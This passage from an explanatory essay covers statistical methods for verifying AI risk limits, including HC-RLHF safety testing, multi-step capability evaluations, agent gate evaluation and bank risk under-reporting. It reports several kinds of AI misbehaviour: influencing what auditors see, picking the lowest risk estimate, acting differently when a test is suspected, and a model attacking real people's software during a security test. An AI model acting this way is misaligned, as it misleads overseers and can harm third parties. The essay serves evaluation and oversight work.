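A system also has to be much safer than the cap to pass reliably. In a test with 3,000 trials, a system with a true risk of 0.05%, half the cap, has a 22% chance of finishing with no violations. With a true risk of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Allowing one violation raises the necessary number of trials to about 4,700, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300.

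The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Under the database version of the office's AI, 99 years out of 100 pass without a wrongful cut-off. After one such year, the formula would put the risk of each of the 10,000 decisions below 0.03%, although the true average is 0.1%. All the decisions depended on the same database, so the year was a single trial of that database. The office would have to watch the database for about 300 years to confirm that it fails in less than 1% of years. It would learn more by shutting down a copy of the database and counting how many people would lose a payment.

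A clean record also means less if the auditors miss violations. If they notice only half of them, 3,000 clean trials support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. An optimizer can exploit this if it influences what the auditors see. For example, auditors who rely on the AI's case notes may wrongly conclude that a resident moved away because the notes include a letter marked "returned". The office's estimator should therefore be a person or program that the AI neither trains nor influences. Someone other than the AI should choose the sample after the AI has made its decisions, and confirm the facts with the residents or with records the AI can't edit.

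### Testing a language model before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combine a safety margin with a separate test. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF and works as follows:

1. The system divides the available prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. It trains the model for helpfulness while keeping the average cost, plus a margin, below a threshold. The margin is deliberately large, because training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts.
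3. The trained model answers the prompts in the safety set. From the costs of these answers, a standard statistical method, Student's *t*-test, gives an upper bound on the true average cost.
4. If the bound is within the threshold, the system returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The developers choose δ, the acceptable chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. The guarantee holds if the sample average follows a normal distribution and users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common after release, and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

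To check the guarantee, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with 1,000 training prompts and δ at 10%. Every returned model met the limit when checked on a large separate set of prompts. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the 10% claim. But the runs drew on overlapping data. All the candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

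Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B, using 4,000 prompts for the safety test and five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF met the three loosest but failed at −9 and −12. Each threshold had only one training run. GPT-4 also compared the two models' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29.

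The safety set protects against chance errors in the sample, but the test uses the same cost model as the training. If that model mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, training can exploit the mistake and the test will repeat it. It is also uncertain whether a score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the extra step that Safe RLHF uses to separate safe scores from unsafe ones. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well.

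The limit also applies to the average harm, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. A *t*-test can also badly underestimate rare, very large harms. If the office simulated 100 years under the database version, it would see no failure 37% of the time. The measured harm would then be zero in every year, and so would the *t*-test's upper bound. Chittepu and colleagues describe an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a maximum possible harm. With a maximum of 1,000 cut-offs, it would give an upper bound of about 122 a year at 95% confidence for the same 100 years, which is valid but 12 times the true average.

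### Violations that take several steps

Some harms happen only if an AI succeeds at several steps in a row. For these harms, evaluators can test each step separately, starting the AI from a prepared state, and combine the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what follows if the AI fails every such trial, a result the paper calls a clean sheet.

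Their example comes from a published evaluation of two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. It divided a dangerous task into four steps and gave each model ten attempts at every step, all of which failed. The question is how many attempts a model could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. The answer depends on what a failure erases. At 97.5% confidence, the 40 failures support these limits:

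| After a failed attempt, the AI | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|
| Goes back to the beginning | 169 |
| Keeps every step it has completed | 10 |

These figures assume a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, the highest rate that would still produce 40 failures in 40 attempts 2.5% of the time. If failures send the AI back to the beginning, it has to succeed four times in a row. The probability of four straight successes is 0.088^4, or about 0.006%, and *B* attempts contain *B* − 3 places where such a run could end. Adding the probabilities for all these places gives a total below 1% up to *B* = 169. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the AI keeps its progress, it needs only four successes at any point, and the chance of that passes 1% at the 11th attempt.

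The gap widens with more attempts. To show that an AI has at most a 0.01% chance of completing a four-step task within a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 clean trials if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if failures erase none. So if the office's AI can close a case only after four separate approvals, a caseworker who spots a problem at the third should cancel the earlier approvals too. Otherwise, the AI only has to keep trying at the third.

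The method assumes, and the trials don't test, that the success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as the rate in real use, whatever has happened before. A shared cause of success at different steps can make this assumption false. Suppose that in 1% of cases the AI discovers a trick that works at every step, and otherwise it always fails. Each step tested alone has a success rate of 1%. If the steps were independent, the AI would complete a two-step task within two attempts 0.01% of the time, but because the same trick works at both steps, it does so 1% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research that found that estimates from separate steps can understate how often an AI completes the whole task.

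### Evidence about an agent that keeps changing

The office would probably replace its AI long before it had collected 7.5 years of stoppages. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied how much the records of an existing agent can show about a changed version. Their method goes through each recorded run until the first point where the new version would act differently:

- If there is no such point, the old record also applies to the new version.
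- If the new version would stop the run there, the operator must have decided in advance how to count a stopped run. The record then supplies the rest.
- If the new version would carry on, the record can't show what happens next. The operator has to rerun the agent from a saved copy of that moment, or accept a range of possible results.

They tried this on an agent that ran commands in a *sandbox*, a closed test environment. A monitor scored how risky each command looked. The researchers counted it as harm if the agent executed a command that broke the sandbox's rules. They recorded 7,200 runs without blocking any commands, then considered two gates that would refuse high-scoring commands and let the agent try something else. They would approve a gate if, at 95% confidence, the chance of harm was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks.

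| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would refuse a command | 14% | 41% |
| Chance of harm, from the records alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Chance of harm, with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Chance of harm, in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The records alone weren't enough to decide either case, but the reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests. With the records already available, the reruns needed about half as many calls to the agent as a live test just large enough to decide both cases. The agent kept acting after a refusal, as in Chen's database experiments. A simpler analysis that counted every refusal as the end of the run would put the first gate's harm at 24.45%, and an operator relying on that figure would approve a gate that the live test rejected.

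The harm limit that records can support also depends on whether they show when harm occurred. In a test of gates that end the run, records that showed harm at each step supported a limit of 6.4%. Without that detail, they supported a looser limit of 15.9%, because nobody could tell whether the harm came before or after the gate would have stopped the run. The office's records should likewise include when each resident lost a payment.

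These tests are far too coarse to verify a limit on rights violations. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched the live result within 1.5 percentage points, which is 15 times the office's cap of 0.1%. The live tests also showed slightly more harm than the reruns in all four comparisons.

Changing the model causes a bigger problem. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs, it reproduced none of 99 runs, so the old records were no evidence of how it would behave. Unless the office can show that a new model behaves like the old one, it has to restart its count of clean stoppages from zero after each upgrade.

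The agents' errors were also correlated. In a further experiment, one agent worked on a task and a second took over from it. Both broke the rules in four times as many runs as would be expected if their errors were independent. Testing the second agent from a clean start gave an estimated 17.8% chance of harm, but the true figure after a handover was 11.5%. Starting it from a saved copy of the handover gave an estimate close to the true figure.

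### Banks that measure their own risk

Besides chance and differences between the test and real use, errors can arise because the people estimating the risk benefit from a low figure. Large banks, for example, estimate the value at risk of their own trading and must hold more capital when the figure is higher. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tests whether banks understate their value at risk when capital is scarce, using 497 quarterly reports from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013.

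The study counted *exceptions*, days on which a bank lost more than its reported VaR. At the 99% level, a bank that reports VaR accurately should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, however risky its trading, because riskier trading should also raise its reported VaR. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the sample average of 0.54. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

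Exceptions averaged 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The overall average of 0.54 would have reassured an auditor because it was slightly below the expected 0.63, but accurate or cautious estimates in the quiet years had offset the failures during the crisis.

Unintentionally worse models might also explain the link between low equity and exceptions. Begley and colleagues therefore examined a threshold in the rules. Regulators take no action against a bank with up to four exceptions in a year, but impose extra scrutiny and capital requirements from the fifth. Banks just above this threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. A bank's modelling skill is unlikely to change abruptly at that point, but its incentives do, because a bank above the threshold has already incurred much of the penalty.

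The regulators' check is also a weak statistical test. A bank whose losses exceed its reported VaR on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate, still has a 44% chance of having four or fewer exceptions over 250 trading days. Even if regulators notice, the penalty comes later, when the bank may find it easier to raise capital.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) also found that when several banks lent jointly to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risk. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk varied systematically with a bank's choice of simulation method, holding period and amount of past data. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

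An AI that can choose how to estimate its own risk could produce the same bias without intending to mislead. Suppose a plan has a true risk of 0.12%, and the office's AI can estimate it from last year's records, from five years of records or from a simulation. Each method is right on average, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. If the AI always uses the lowest of the three estimates, it will report about 0.095% on average, just under the cap. The office should commit to a method before seeing its result, and compare the estimates with later violations separately for each kind of decision and each period. It should check most closely when the budget is nearly used up, because a low estimate helps the AI most then.

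### Models that suspect a test

All these tests rely on the AI behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness that a judging model connected to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An online post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from the company's published report and criticizes the report for giving little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

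A model that suspects it is in a simulation might be more careful because it expects somebody to check, which would make it look too safe, or less careful because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation.

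Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the AI suspects a test. Suppose the office runs 3,000 clean trials and its AI suspects a test in 90% of them. If the office can't assume that the AI would behave equally well otherwise, only the other 300 trials count, and they support a limit of 3/300, or 1%, instead of 0.1%. Collecting 3,000 trials without suspicion would take 30,000 in total. Even those 3,000 might not be representative, because the AI may be less likely to suspect a test when the case is simple.

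Counting them also requires knowing when the model suspects a test, which evaluators often learn from its written reasoning. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are also weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

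Telling an agent about a safeguard can also change its behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on its tasks more often than the records of unannounced runs predicted. An office should therefore announce its checks in both testing and normal use, or in neither.

The office can reduce the difference between tests and real use by auditing real decisions. At first, the AI would propose decisions on actual cases while caseworkers made the final decisions. Once the AI was in charge, the office would fully investigate a random sample of its decisions to stop payments before they took effect. If the office drew the sample only after the AI had decided, the AI could not tell which cases the auditors would examine. It could still behave differently once it noticed that the caseworkers had gone, so the sampling would have to continue for as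 long as the AI made decisions.
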